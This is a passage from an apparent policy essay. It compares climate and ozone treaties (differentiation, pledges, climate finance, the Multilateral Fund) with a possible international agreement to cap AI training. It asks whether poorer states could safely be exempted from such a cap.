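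The two reasons for asking more of some countries, their past emissions and their wealth, no longer always apply to the same countries. Qatar and Singapore are rich, but their populations are small and their total past emissions are modest. Ukraine has a long industrial history but little money. China has become a very large historical emitter and a much richer country since the convention opened for signature. A country's share of past emissions also depends on the starting date, and Britain's is much larger when counted from 1850 than from 1990. Some researchers have combined past emissions and wealth in a single index, such as the Greenhouse Development Rights formula, but governments have never adopted one.

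### Duty, timing and money

An agreement can vary what each state must do, when it must do it, or how much it pays. Negotiators often argue about all three at once under the name of differentiation, which can obscure how differently they affect emissions. An exemption leaves some emissions uncontrolled, and a delay leaves them uncontrolled for a while. Unequal payment need not leave any uncontrolled, because a rich country can pay for a cut that a poor one makes.

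The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, differentiated between countries by timing. It set dates for all of them to reach the same end point, but gave developing countries that used little of the harmful chemicals ten more years to phase them out. From 1990, a fund also helped these countries with their extra costs.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets only for developed countries, which together were to cut emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. It set no date or income level at which a developing country would take on a target, so developing countries were in effect exempt. Supporters often described the arrangement differently, as rich countries going first and the others following.

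This feature kept the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997, five months before the negotiations ended, the Senate voted 95 to 0 to oppose any agreement that would bind the United States without also binding developing countries in the same period. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol anyway but never asked the Senate to ratify it.

| What differs | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
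| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | Binding emission targets for developed countries only | Every state must make a pledge, and each chooses what to pledge |
| Timing | Developed countries go first, with no date for the others | Developed countries should already have absolute targets for their whole economies; developing countries "are encouraged to move over time" towards such targets |
| Money | The richer developed countries pay | Developed countries must pay; others may do so voluntarily |

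The convention and Kyoto defined "developed" countries by listing them in annexes written in 1992. Governments have barely changed the lists since, so Saudi Arabia, Singapore and South Korea still count as developing. The Paris Agreement refers to developed and developing countries without defining either term.

### What Paris added

Under Article 2.2 of UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, parties are to apply the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, in the light of different ...". The last seven words were new to the treaties. In *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, Rajamani, an international lawyer who worked on the UN secretariat's drafting team in Paris, traces them to a compromise between the United States and China that entered the UN negotiations at Lima in December 2014. Rajamani argues that the phrase makes the principle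 dynamic, because a country's responsibilities change with its circumstances without anyone having to amend a list.

Negotiators also fought over the verb. Many developing countries wanted the Paris Agreement to say that it "shall be implemented on the basis of" the principle. Developed countries preferred to say that the agreement "reflects" it, which would have implied that the principle required nothing more of them than the agreement did. The final wording, "will be implemented to reflect", leaves developing countries free to argue that the principle requires more of developed countries.

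The deal then nearly failed over one word. The French hosts had written in the final text that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets, while developing countries "should" increase their efforts. The United States had no such target in its own law, and a binding one would probably have needed the Senate's consent. After discussions in the hall and high-level talks outside it, the secretariat declared the "shall" a typographical error and changed it to "should".

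So the Paris Agreement does not bind any state, rich or poor, to cut its emissions by a set amount. Rajamani points out that a state writing its own pledge can take account of its circumstances and means, but nothing in the process adjusts the pledge to the state's past contribution to the harm. That contribution, the first of the two reasons for differentiation, now matters mainly in the rules about money.

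The softer kind of timing has had some effect. In 2025 China pledged to bring its emissions 7 to 10 percent below their peak by 2035, its first target for an absolute cut across the whole economy. Critics called the target low, but China had resisted any such target during the Kyoto years.

### Pledges without a penalty

At Warsaw in 2013, governments agreed to set their own pledges, called nationally determined contributions. Each government decides what its pledge covers, how strict it is, and whether it depends on foreign help. Under Article 4.2 of the Paris Agreement, each state must "prepare, communicate and maintain" pledges that it "intends to achieve", and must take domestic measures aimed at achieving them, but it doesn't have to succeed. The European Union and small island states wanted to require states to achieve their pledges, but the United States, China and India opposed this.

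States must submit a new pledge every five years, and each pledge is supposed to go beyond the last. Each government judges for itself whether its pledge does. States report on their progress every two years, and outside experts review the reports. A global stocktake every five years assesses only collective progress, so it can show that the world is falling short but not which countries are. A committee oversees compliance and must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

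Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, with 30 percent added, and lost the right to sell emission permits. Canada's emissions were far above its target, and it gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011, before the first period had ended. Japan and Russia stayed in but refused targets for the second period, so they had no second-period allowance from which a shortfall could be deducted. A state will accept a penalty only if leaving the agreement would be worse for it. Rajamani reports that by 2015 both developed and developing countries feared another enforcement branch like Kyoto's.

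The pledges would also have been hard to enforce. Some were percentage cuts, but India's included a promise to propagate a "healthy and sustainable way of living", and some were conditional on money from abroad. And because governments chose their own targets, penalties for missing them would lead cautious governments to choose easy ones.

In an AI agreement built this way, the United States and China would each announce a cap on training compute that it intended to keep, and neither could enforce the other's cap. Weak climate pledges are still useful because each country's emissions add to the total harm, so any cut reduces it somewhat. But a pledge to cap compute would give neither country much confidence that its rival was complying.

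### The 100 billion dollars

The old division between rich and poor countries remains strongest in finance. Under Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement, developed countries "shall provide" financial help, while others are only "encouraged" to. The best-known promise came earlier, in 2009, when developed countries said that by 2020 they would mobilize $100 billion a year for climate action in developing countries. They later extended the goal to 2025. They didn't divide the sum among themselves, so when they missed the goal in 2020 and 2021, no single government had broken its promise.

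The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, tracks progress toward the $100 billion climate finance goal at the donors' request. It counted $83 billion in 2020 and $90 billion in 2021. The total first passed the goal in 2022, at $115.9 billion, then rose to $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024, according to IISD's *USD 100 billion climate finance goal exceeded*.

The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2024* adds up four kinds of finance. For 2024, Argus Media gives these as $43.9 billion that developed countries provided directly, $57.7 billion for their share of what development banks and climate funds provided, $4.6 billion in export credits, and $30.5 billion in private investment that public money helped to attract.

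Total climate finance grew by $3.9 billion in 2024, but public finance fell. Direct government money dropped by $6.3 billion, and the banks and funds offset only $3.6 billion of that. Private investment rose by $7.6 billion. Governments could therefore truthfully report a record total even though taxpayers in rich countries had committed less.

Loans made up 67 percent of the public money in 2024 and grants 29 percent, and the OECD counts loans at face value. A $100 million loan at market rates therefore adds $100 million to the total, although the borrower will repay all of it with interest. Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025), written with the aid charity CARE, estimates that the $116 billion reported for 2022 was worth only $28 billion to $35 billion. The precise figure is debatable because part of the difference is a judgment about how much of a project counts as climate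 work, but the objection to counting loans in full is much harder to answer.

Much of the climate finance reported by providers can't be traced to payments. For ONE Data, the research arm of an anti-poverty campaign, Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026) matched promises to recorded payments in *The Climate Finance Files*. They could trace $60.4 billion in payments against the $101.6 billion of public finance reported for 2024. Of the remaining $41 billion, $11.9 billion doesn't appear in the providers' own project records. The other $29.2 billion is the amount by which new commitments exceeded payments, and about half of that is due in later years. Four development banks publish no project payments, so the $60.4 billion is best read as a minimum, and the gap as partly delay and partly poor bookkeeping.

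Low-income countries get little of the total. They received $9.6 billion in 2024, down from $11.1 billion in 2022, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). Adaptation, or protection against a changing climate, accounted for a quarter of the total, down from a third in 2020. A lender can expect a return from a railway or a solar farm but not from a sea wall. Rivera and colleagues found that one high-speed railway in India received more climate finance than all the off-grid solar power and mini-grids recorded in developing countries.

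Governments could just as easily inflate the reported value of the AI benefits they share. A government could value inference access at the list price, which may be far above what it costs to provide, or count a discounted cloud contract as aid. The state with 5,000 chips should ask for a stated amount of computing each year from a named supplier that is obliged to deliver it.

### The Baku goal and the loss and damage fund

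At the November 2024 conference in Baku, developed countries agreed to take the lead in reaching at least $300 billion a year by 2035, a goal that succeeds the earlier $100 billion one. The same decision calls on "all actors" to raise finance from all public and private sources to $1.3 trillion a year by 2035, but it makes no particular party responsible for that total. The larger figure matches an expert group's estimate, cited by Oxfam, of the outside finance that developing countries other than China will need by then. India objected to the deal after the conference president had declared it adopted.

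The $300 billion is also less of an increase than it looks, because governments may count all of the development banks' climate lending towards it. The OECD's figures for the old goal leave out the part that reflects developing countries' own shares in the banks. In 2024 that part came to $20.8 billion, plus nearly $7 billion of private investment it helped attract. Adding both raises the 2024 total to about $164 billion with no new money. Annual growth of a little under 6 percent would then bring it to $300 billion in 2035.

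In climate negotiations, "loss and damage" means harm that nobody prevented or could adapt to, such as land lost to the sea. Small island states began asking for help with it in 1991. Rich governments resisted because such payments look like compensation, and they secured a provision in the decision accompanying the Paris Agreement that the agreement's article on loss and damage creates no liability. In 2022 they agreed to a fund, but contributions are voluntary.

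Governments had pledged only about $800 million to the loss and damage fund by late 2025. Its first round of grants offered $250 million, capped at $20 million per request. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) links to an analysis of a $20 million claim by Nepal, which would cover 0.7 percent of the cost of its floods. Governments also provide little money for loss and damage outside the fund. Oxfam and CARE estimate that at most 1 percent of direct government climate finance in 2022 went to it.

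### The quarrel over who owes what

Developing countries also question whether climate finance adds to other aid. Article 4.3 of the convention requires developed countries to provide "new and additional" money, but governments never agreed on a baseline to measure it against. The South Centre (2013), a think tank founded by developing countries, concluded that donors' reports made it hard to tell whether donors had complied. Oxfam and CARE find that climate projects now take up about a quarter of aid budgets. A donor may therefore report more climate finance when it has only moved a country's aid from a health program to a wind farm.

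They also object to debt because, in their view, the rich caused most of the warming and now earn interest on loans to the people it harms. This objection is strong when a heavily indebted country borrows to build a sea wall, but weaker when the loan funds a profitable solar farm that the borrower would otherwise have financed with a more expensive loan.

Donors reply that they have met the goal for three years, that their own budgets are tight, and that only private investors have money on the scale required. Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026) reports that Western governments have also pressed wealthy states still classed as developing, such as China and Saudi Arabia, to contribute. Those states have long resisted any wording that would make their voluntary help compulsory. Some already provide a good deal. Higgins (2026),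 in *$102 Billion in Climate Finance Beyond the “Usual Suspects”*, describes a World Resources Institute analysis that found $102 billion from countries outside the traditional group of contributors.

The donors are right that China and the Gulf states are able to pay, and at least partly right about China's past emissions. But neither point excuses the donors for falling short of what they promised. When rich countries set the $100 billion goal in 2009, China was already the world's largest emitter, and they knew it would not help pay.

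### Where the regime stands at the end of 2026

Climate finance now looks likely to shrink. Most donors' multi-year pledges ran out in 2025. Gabbatiss (2026) reports in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* that only five countries have announced new ones, and Britain is the only major donor among them. Public pledges for the next few years come to $11.7 billion a year, down from about $40 billion. Germany, France and Japan may still announce theirs, and governments can spend money they never pledged, so actual payments will probably fall by less than 70 percent. Even so, countries that provided 64 percent of direct government climate finance in 2024 have since cut their aid budgets or plan to, according to Rivera and colleagues. Such forecasts can be too pessimistic. In 2025 Oxfam and CARE expected public finance to have dropped to $87 billion in 2024, but the OECD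 later counted $101.6 billion.

The United States has left the bargain almost entirely. It has now left the Paris Agreement for the second time, having left in 2020 and rejoined in 2021. Once it has also left the convention, it will have no treaty duty to pay anything. Other developed countries could make up the difference, but no rule requires them to, because the $300 billion goal, like the old one, is collective and sets no amount for each country.

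Developing countries have meanwhile won an important legal argument. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion that the UN General Assembly had requested after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The judges held unanimously that states have binding duties to protect the climate, and that a state that breaches them may have to make reparation. They also found that governments are not free to put whatever they like in their pledges. Under the opinion, as Oxfam summarizes it, developed countries must provide financial help in a manner and at a level that allows the world to meet the Paris goals.

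The court also concluded that the seven words added in Paris leave the core of the principle intact but allow for a country's status as developed or developing to change. That helps the donors' case against China and the Gulf states. The court also found that customary law requires states to prevent serious harm to the climate. Customary law binds states whether or not they belong to a treaty, so the United States can't escape every duty by withdrawing. But the opinion is advisory, like the court's 1996 opinion on nuclear disarmament, and no one can compel a government to follow it.

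The annual conferences have made less progress. In Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, governments called for tripling adaptation finance by 2035 but could not agree to include a plan for moving away from fossil fuels. The Brazilian hosts pursued the plan as a voluntary initiative.

The same dispute caused the main agreement to fail a year later at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey. The conference ended on 22 November 2026, two days late. The EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the hosts' proposed "Antalya pact" in the final hours, Carbon Brief reports. The text lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Governments also did not decide on a $120 billion target for adaptation.

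Chatterjee and Kung (2026) give the view of many developing countries in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. They write for Third World Network, an advocacy group, and rely heavily on unnamed negotiators. In their account, many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance, but the EU threatened to walk out unless the pact mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. The two accounts largely agree on which parties refused but disagree on which were being unreasonable. Both also show that developing countries are divided. Fiji and Panama took part in the last-minute talks alongside the EU and Britain, while the African and Arab groups opposed putting the fossil-fuel plan in the decision.

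The conference did adopt many smaller measures. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* lists arrangements for the Adaptation Fund, which will move from the Kyoto Protocol to serve only the Paris Agreement, with developing countries keeping a majority on its board. Around 80 countries also signed a pledge, outside the formal negotiations, to get 35 percent of the world's final energy from electricity by 2035. Formal decisions need consensus, so a few governments can block a text that most would accept, and more of the ambitious work is moving to voluntary coalitions like this one.

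### Participation and emissions

The bargain did very well on participation. Nearly every state joined the convention, which placed little burden on developing countries. Most of them also joined Kyoto, but its binding targets covered a shrinking share of emissions as Asia grew and some rich countries dropped out. Coverage rose again when countries began setting their own pledges. By the end of October 2015, before the Paris conference opened, governments responsible for 86 percent of global emissions had submitted one. Today only Iran, Libya, Yemen and the United States are outside the Paris Agreement.

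The record on emissions is much worse. Every country that stayed committed to its first Kyoto target met it, nine of them by buying credits from other countries. But much of the reduction came from the collapse of Soviet-era industry, most of which happened before any country had signed the protocol. Global greenhouse gas emissions are now about 50 percent higher than in 1990. *Global Climate Finance Hits $1.9tn a Year* (Climate Solutions News, 2026) cites UN reports from October 2026 that current national pledges would cut emissions by about 6 percent by 2035. The UN's scientific panel has estimated that a good chance of staying below 2°C requires a cut of around 35 percent from 2019 levels.

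The outlook has still improved since 2015, when the UN Environment Programme expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century. By 2025 its projection under existing policies had fallen to about 2.8°C. It is uncertain how much the treaties contributed. German subsidies and Chinese factories made solar panels cheap, and many governments would have bought them without the Paris Agreement. The agreement probably helped by persuading investors that demand would last, but no one has cleanly separated that effect from the effect of falling prices.

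Climate pledges became easier to keep as cheap solar panels helped make clean power a good substitute for coal. But a state that stops training larger AI models has no obvious substitute for them, and it gives up more each time researchers find a new use for AI.

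## Whether poorer states can be exempted when one failure could harm everyone

Kyoto's exemptions left a growing share of the world's emissions without limits, but each ton that Germany avoided still helped, whatever happened in exempt countries such as Indonesia. With AI, if a single uncontrolled project could cause a global catastrophe, restraint everywhere else might not help, and exempting poorer states would look reckless. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) nevertheless favors a more inclusive and equitable framework for governing AI globally. Whether an AI agreement could safely require less of poorer states, as the climate treaties do, depends on how much one state's failure would undermine everyone else's efforts. Economists have studied this kind of public goods problem since the 1980s.

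### Sums and minimums

A public good, such as clean air, is available to everyone if it is available to anyone, and one person's use leaves no less for the rest. Economists long assumed that the total amount, X, was the sum of what each member of a group contributed. For n states contributing x₁, x₂ and so on:

X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can also combine in other ways. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides:

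X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution counts and the others add nothing.

Suppose three states contribute 8, 8 and 2 units of effort. If one of the stronger states raises its effort to 10, the total rises from 18 to 20, but the minimum stays at 2. This reduces additive harm, which depends on total effort, but not weakest-link harm, which depends on the minimum and falls only when the least careful state does more.

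Many real problems lie between the weakest-link and best-shot cases. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gave a formula for these problems that ranks contributions by size and gives the smallest the most weight.

Free riding should be a smaller problem under the weakest-link rule, where the smallest contribution sets the level of protection for everyone. A state that slacks lowers its own protection along with everyone else's, whereas if contributions were added together it would still enjoy most of what the others provide. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this in experiments where players contributed in turn. But nobody gains by doing more than the least willing member. In Hirshleifer's two-person example, both end up contributing the amount that the less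 willing one prefers. If the other wants more protection, it has to make contributing more worthwhile for its partner.

A willing state may also be unable to do its part. Smallpox eradication required every country to eliminate the disease, and some could not do it alone. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) found that the benefits to the world were more than 400 times the costs, yet the campaign struggled to raise money and very nearly failed. In theory, neither the eradication effort nor its financing should have been vulnerable to free riding.

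The weak link can be one region within a country. Barrett (2004) observed in *Economics of eradication vs control of infectious diseases* that eradication depends on the place with the least favorable conditions, which for polio might be the Nigerian state of Kano. Kano's government had suspended vaccination in 2003 because of rumors that the vaccine was contaminated, a problem that more money alone would not have fixed. Polio from northern Nigeria then spread to some 20 countries.

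### What an exemption costs

The following two illustrations use invented numbers.

Suppose exempt states produce 10 of every 100 units of the world's emissions and change nothing, while all other states halve theirs from 90 to 45. The total falls to 55, a cut of 45 percent, compared with 50 percent if every state halved its emissions. Even if the exempt states doubled theirs to 20, the total would still fall by 35 percent.

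Suppose that five states are exempt from an AI agreement and that each has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, independently of the others. Every other state has reduced its own chance to zero. The risk of a catastrophe in any one year is then 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent. Over ten years it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or a little over 39 percent. The other states' safety does not offset this risk. Exempting only one of the five would still leave a risk of almost 10 percent over the decade.

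This result depends heavily on the assumed 1 percent. When the chances are small, the combined risk is close to their sum (4.9 percent here, compared with a sum of 5), so each state adds to the danger roughly in proportion to its own chance of causing it. If the agreement instead exempted a hundred states, each with a yearly chance of one in 100,000, together they would add about 1 percent over ten years, a fortieth of what the five states added. That is still a high risk for a global catastrophe, but it makes sense to worry about some states far more than others, even if any state could in principle cause the harm.

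### The argument against exemptions

The argument from catastrophic potential can be set out in three steps:

1. Uncontrolled advanced AI is a weakest-link harm, because a failure in one state could bring catastrophe on all of them.
2. A state that is exempt from an agreement can develop such AI, or host others who do, so each exemption leaves a weak link.
3. An AI restraint bargain must therefore impose the same duties on every state.

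Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the argument most directly in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of the present course of AI development. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think any group that built it with current methods would probably lose control of it, endangering everyone, wherever the group was based. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused without binding anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

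### Whether one failure would reach everyone

People can accept a milder version of the first step without believing in superintelligence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from several regions, holds that misuse or malfunction in one place can cause harm anywhere. That is hard to dispute, since software crosses borders easily. But the case against exemptions depends on the harm being catastrophic, which this claim doesn't establish.

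Some catastrophes also fit the weakest-link pattern better than others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists four: loss of control over AI, misuse, war between great powers, and a lasting worldwide tyranny or something similar. One developer could be enough to cause the first, and one terrorist group with a capable model could be enough to cause the second. Exempting a small, poor country would not make either of the other two noticeably more likely, because such a country is not a great power and probably only a state with an enormous lead could impose its rule on the world.

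Other countries might also be able to contain a failure. If one laboratory developed and shared a vaccine against an engineered virus, everyone would benefit, which is an example of the best-shot rule. Scher and colleagues doubt that countries can rely on defense. They expect at least one new technology, possibly biological weapons, to be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against, and they point out that attackers may have capable AI before defenders are ready. This is plausible for some threats, but if defenses stop even some failures, an exempt state is less dangerous than the weakest-link formula implies.

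Many experts doubt that such a catastrophe is likely. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that experts disagree about how likely or how close a loss of human control is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, who were asked to assume that someone develops AI able to outperform humans at every task. Of those who answered, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, while most put the chance lower.

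A government that shares these doubts has less reason to oppose exemptions, but also less reason to want a cap on training at all. Its main disagreement is with the purpose of the agreement rather than the exemptions. If it joins anyway, it will regard its restraint as a favor to more worried governments and expect something in return.

Some of AI's other harms are closer to additive. Global job losses depend on how much work employers everywhere hand over to AI, so lighter rules for a few small economies would change the total very little. Scholefield and colleagues leave the labor market and global inequality out of their review because the proposals they discuss mostly regulate the training of large models and don't directly address either issue. An agreement that did cover such harms could safely give poorer states more lenient terms on them while holding every state to the same limit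 on training.

### Whether exempt states would be weak links

Most poor states can't train a frontier model today, and many have no large data center. The middle-income state with 5,000 chips is better equipped than most of them, and it would still need 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. If a cap bound only the United States and China, the first countries to exceed it would probably be rich ones with researchers, such as France, South Korea or the Gulf states. People usually use the weak-link argument to oppose concessions to poor states, but for the next few years it applies more strongly to these rich countries.

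Poorer states won't stay incapable. Scher and colleagues report that better algorithms have cut the operations needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train now would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ in four years. The state's 5,000 chips could do that in 71 days, without the state buying any more. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth of improvement by itself. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had already warned that better algorithms and hardware could eventually put seriously harmful systems within reach of many more actors.

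The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would slow this trend by restricting research as well as training. The research restrictions make exemptions harder to defend, because researchers in an exempt state could publish the methods that everyone else had agreed not to look for.

Developers might also move to exempt states. There is no record of AI companies doing this because no international cap on training exists, but something similar has happened in shipping. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the world's largest ship registries. Most of the owners live elsewhere and register there partly because it is cheap and the rules are convenient. A small government could earn a lot of money by offering AI companies similar terms.

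Frontier AI development could move to an exempt country quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a treaty among the NATO states and China, and assumes that other countries outside it have "much less but non-negligible" ability to develop frontier AI. Finke considers the case where one of these countries gets enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt data center is scheduled to take 12 months. The host country would still need the chips, which suppliers could refuse to sell. But a fixed list of exempt countries, like the one written for the climate convention in 1992, could be dangerously out of date within a year.

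The nuclear regime handles this problem more cleverly than the climate regime. About half of the NPT's members have little or no nuclear material, and most of these have a "small quantities protocol" with the IAEA, which suspends most routine inspection procedures. These states have still renounced nuclear weapons completely, and they lose the lighter treatment if they acquire more than a modest amount of material. An AI agreement could likewise apply its cap to every state from the start but exempt those with few chips from most inspections. A state would lose this exemption automatically when its chips, or those that foreign companies operated on its territory, passed a set number.

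So the case against exemptions is strong for the cap itself and weak for the paperwork around it.

### The same duty at different costs

The argument does not require every state to bear the same burden. An agreement can forbid all of them to train models above a certain size and still leave open who pays for inspectors, who compensates the owners of idle chips, and who gets access to existing models. Similarly, in the eradication of smallpox, Ethiopia and Somalia had to eliminate the disease as completely as Sweden had, but other governments and the World Health Organization helped them do it.

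If anything, the weakest-link premise strengthens a poor state's claim to help. Hirshleifer observes that under this rule each member has a veto over how much of the public good anyone gets. Because emissions add up, a small country that refuses to cut them does the others almost no harm, so they can ignore it. If one country's refusal could ruin an AI agreement, the others should be willing to pay a lot to bring it in. A rich government can't consistently call a poor state's cooperation indispensable and offer nothing for it. The poor state's threat to refuse isn't fully credible, though, because its own citizens would suffer in the catastrophe too.

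An AI agreement could use threats instead of payment to get states to join. Scher and colleagues suggest offering member states security and access to AI infrastructure, and using economic sanctions where stronger incentives are necessary. The ozone treaty used both payment and threats.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required countries to cut CFCs by only about half. In 1990 governments agreed that both rich and poor countries would stop using them, but by different dates. In 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Later amendments extended this approach to other chemicals.

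| Chemicals | Deadline for developed countries | Deadline for developing countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CFCs | 1996 | 2010 |
| Methyl bromide (a pesticide) | 2005 | 2015 |
| HCFCs (the first substitutes for CFCs) | 2020 | 2030 |
| HFCs (later substitutes) | Down to 15% of baseline by 2036 | Down to 20% by 2045, or 15% by 2047 for a smaller group |

The deadlines for methyl bromide and HCFCs leave room for a few continuing uses, such as servicing old equipment.

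The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, the treaty's clause on developing countries, gave the original ten-year grace period only to those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year and stayed below that level throughout the period. This limit was roughly a quarter of what the average American used in 1986, so developing countries could expand their use for a while but never come close to the American level. The delay gave them time to find money and introduce alternatives, as edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs* explains.

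Many developing countries did not consider a delay enough. China and India stayed out until governments agreed in London in 1990 to set up a fund that would pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The London amendment (Ozone Secretariat, *Annex II*, 1990) also added the developmental needs of developing countries to the preamble.

The Multilateral Fund covers "incremental costs", the extra expense of switching away from the controlled chemicals. Under its current rules for HFCs, these include the profits a factory loses when it closes, compensation for its workers, and the cost of patents on substitutes. The committee that approves projects had seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones (Multilateral Fund, 2025). Donors therefore can't run the fund alone, as they can their own aid programs.

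The fund also guards against governments building factories to be paid for closing them. Its committee agreed on the HFC rules in December 2024 but set the cut-off for most countries at 1 January 2020, so factories installed after that date don't qualify. A fund for AI restraint would need the same protection. The state with 5,000 chips might claim compensation for any that the cap made useless, but it shouldn't be able to claim for another 5,000 bought after the cut-off.

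Trade sanctions gave developing countries a further reason to join. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, describes how the protocol imposed them on countries that stayed out, once enough others had signed. Staying out became more expensive as more countries joined. The sanctions also reassured governments that their competitors would have to make the same change. Kyoto had no similar sanctions, and it left more than 150 countries free to benefit from other countries' cuts.

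Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the Montreal Protocol, and Finke notes that no country has withdrawn. The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The Multilateral Fund has helped 144 countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. By mid-2025 it had approved 10,198 projects worth $4.28 billion. These had eliminated 498,605 tons of chemicals a year, weighted by the damage each does to ozone, slightly more than the 488,766 tons the fund had expected. The average cost was about $8,600 per weighted ton. The projects have cost about $126 million a year, less than a thousandth of the climate finance that the OECD counted for 2024.

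It's difficult to say how much credit the fund deserves for this success. Substitutes for CFCs turned out to be fairly cheap, as Anomaly points out, and exporters faced the threat of sanctions anyway. The timing of China's and India's decisions is good evidence that money affected participation, but it doesn't show how quickly their factories would have changed without the fund.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes putting the most advanced AI development under one international body, cites the Montreal Protocol's shift from CFCs to safer HFCs as evidence that countries can act together against a dangerous technology. The HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to cut those too. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and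 use of HFCs peaked in 2023.

### What an AI agreement could copy

The grace period for developing countries was safe because ozone damage is additive. Barrett groups ozone depletion with climate change as a problem that doesn't need every country's cooperation. Developing countries went on using CFCs for another decade or more, but the damage was proportional to how much they used, and the per-person cap kept that fairly small.

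The Montreal Protocol has survived cheating for the same reason. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one important CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the discovery became public. The episode delayed the ozone layer's recovery by a few years at most. Measurements still show more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, in the air than countries' reports can explain. At their November 2026 meeting, governments encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

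An AI agreement that gave dangerous states ten years to comply would carry a very different kind of risk. In the illustration with five exempt states, a ten-year grace period would create the full 39 percent risk, even if all five complied fully from the eleventh year. A delay would be tolerable only for states that could not reach the cap in the meantime, and those states would give up little by accepting the cap immediately.

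The Montreal Protocol also has a release clause that an AI agreement would have to change. Under Article 5, as under the climate convention, developing countries' ability to comply depends on the money and technology they receive. Article 5 adds that a country that has taken every practicable step but can't comply because the help was inadequate may notify the secretariat. The other members then consider what to do at their next meeting, and no one can begin non-compliance proceedings against the country before then. This is fair to the country, and a year's delay does little harm to the ozone layer. But if late payment released a state from a cap on AI training, any budget dispute among the donors could endanger everyone. A safer clause would keep the cap in force and penalize the donors, for example by letting the unpaid state suspend its own dues or draw on money the donors had deposited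 in advance.

The Multilateral Fund is the easiest part to copy, at least for states with no realistic prospect of training a frontier model. Their extra costs would mostly be for registering chips, training officials and receiving inspectors, which a committee could easily estimate. The fund already pays standard sums to countries that use small amounts of HFCs. The smallest users, which need less than 15 tons a year to service equipment, get $135,000 to achieve their first 10 percent cut. Compensating states that could otherwise build a serious AI industry would be harder, because nobody can verify how much they are giving up.

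Even Montreal's donors don't always provide what experts say is needed. Governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier years. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The previous package, from 2023, was about $1 billion, as Refindustry's *MOP 35 decides to replenish of the Multilateral Fund* reported. The secretariat calls the new sum adequate, and the fund did have almost $600 million unspent in May 2025, so projects may not suffer much. If they do, some factories and repair shops will keep using HFCs for a few more years. Under an AI agreement, however, states would have to observe the cap from the first day, so the money to help them do so would have to be in the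 fund before then.

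## Whether permitted AI can be separated from dangerous AI

The NPT's promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology depends on inspectors being able to tell a power program from a weapons program. An AI agreement that made a similar promise would need a way to tell permitted AI from dangerous AI, but AI has no property as easy to measure as uranium enrichment.

### How inspectors sort uranium

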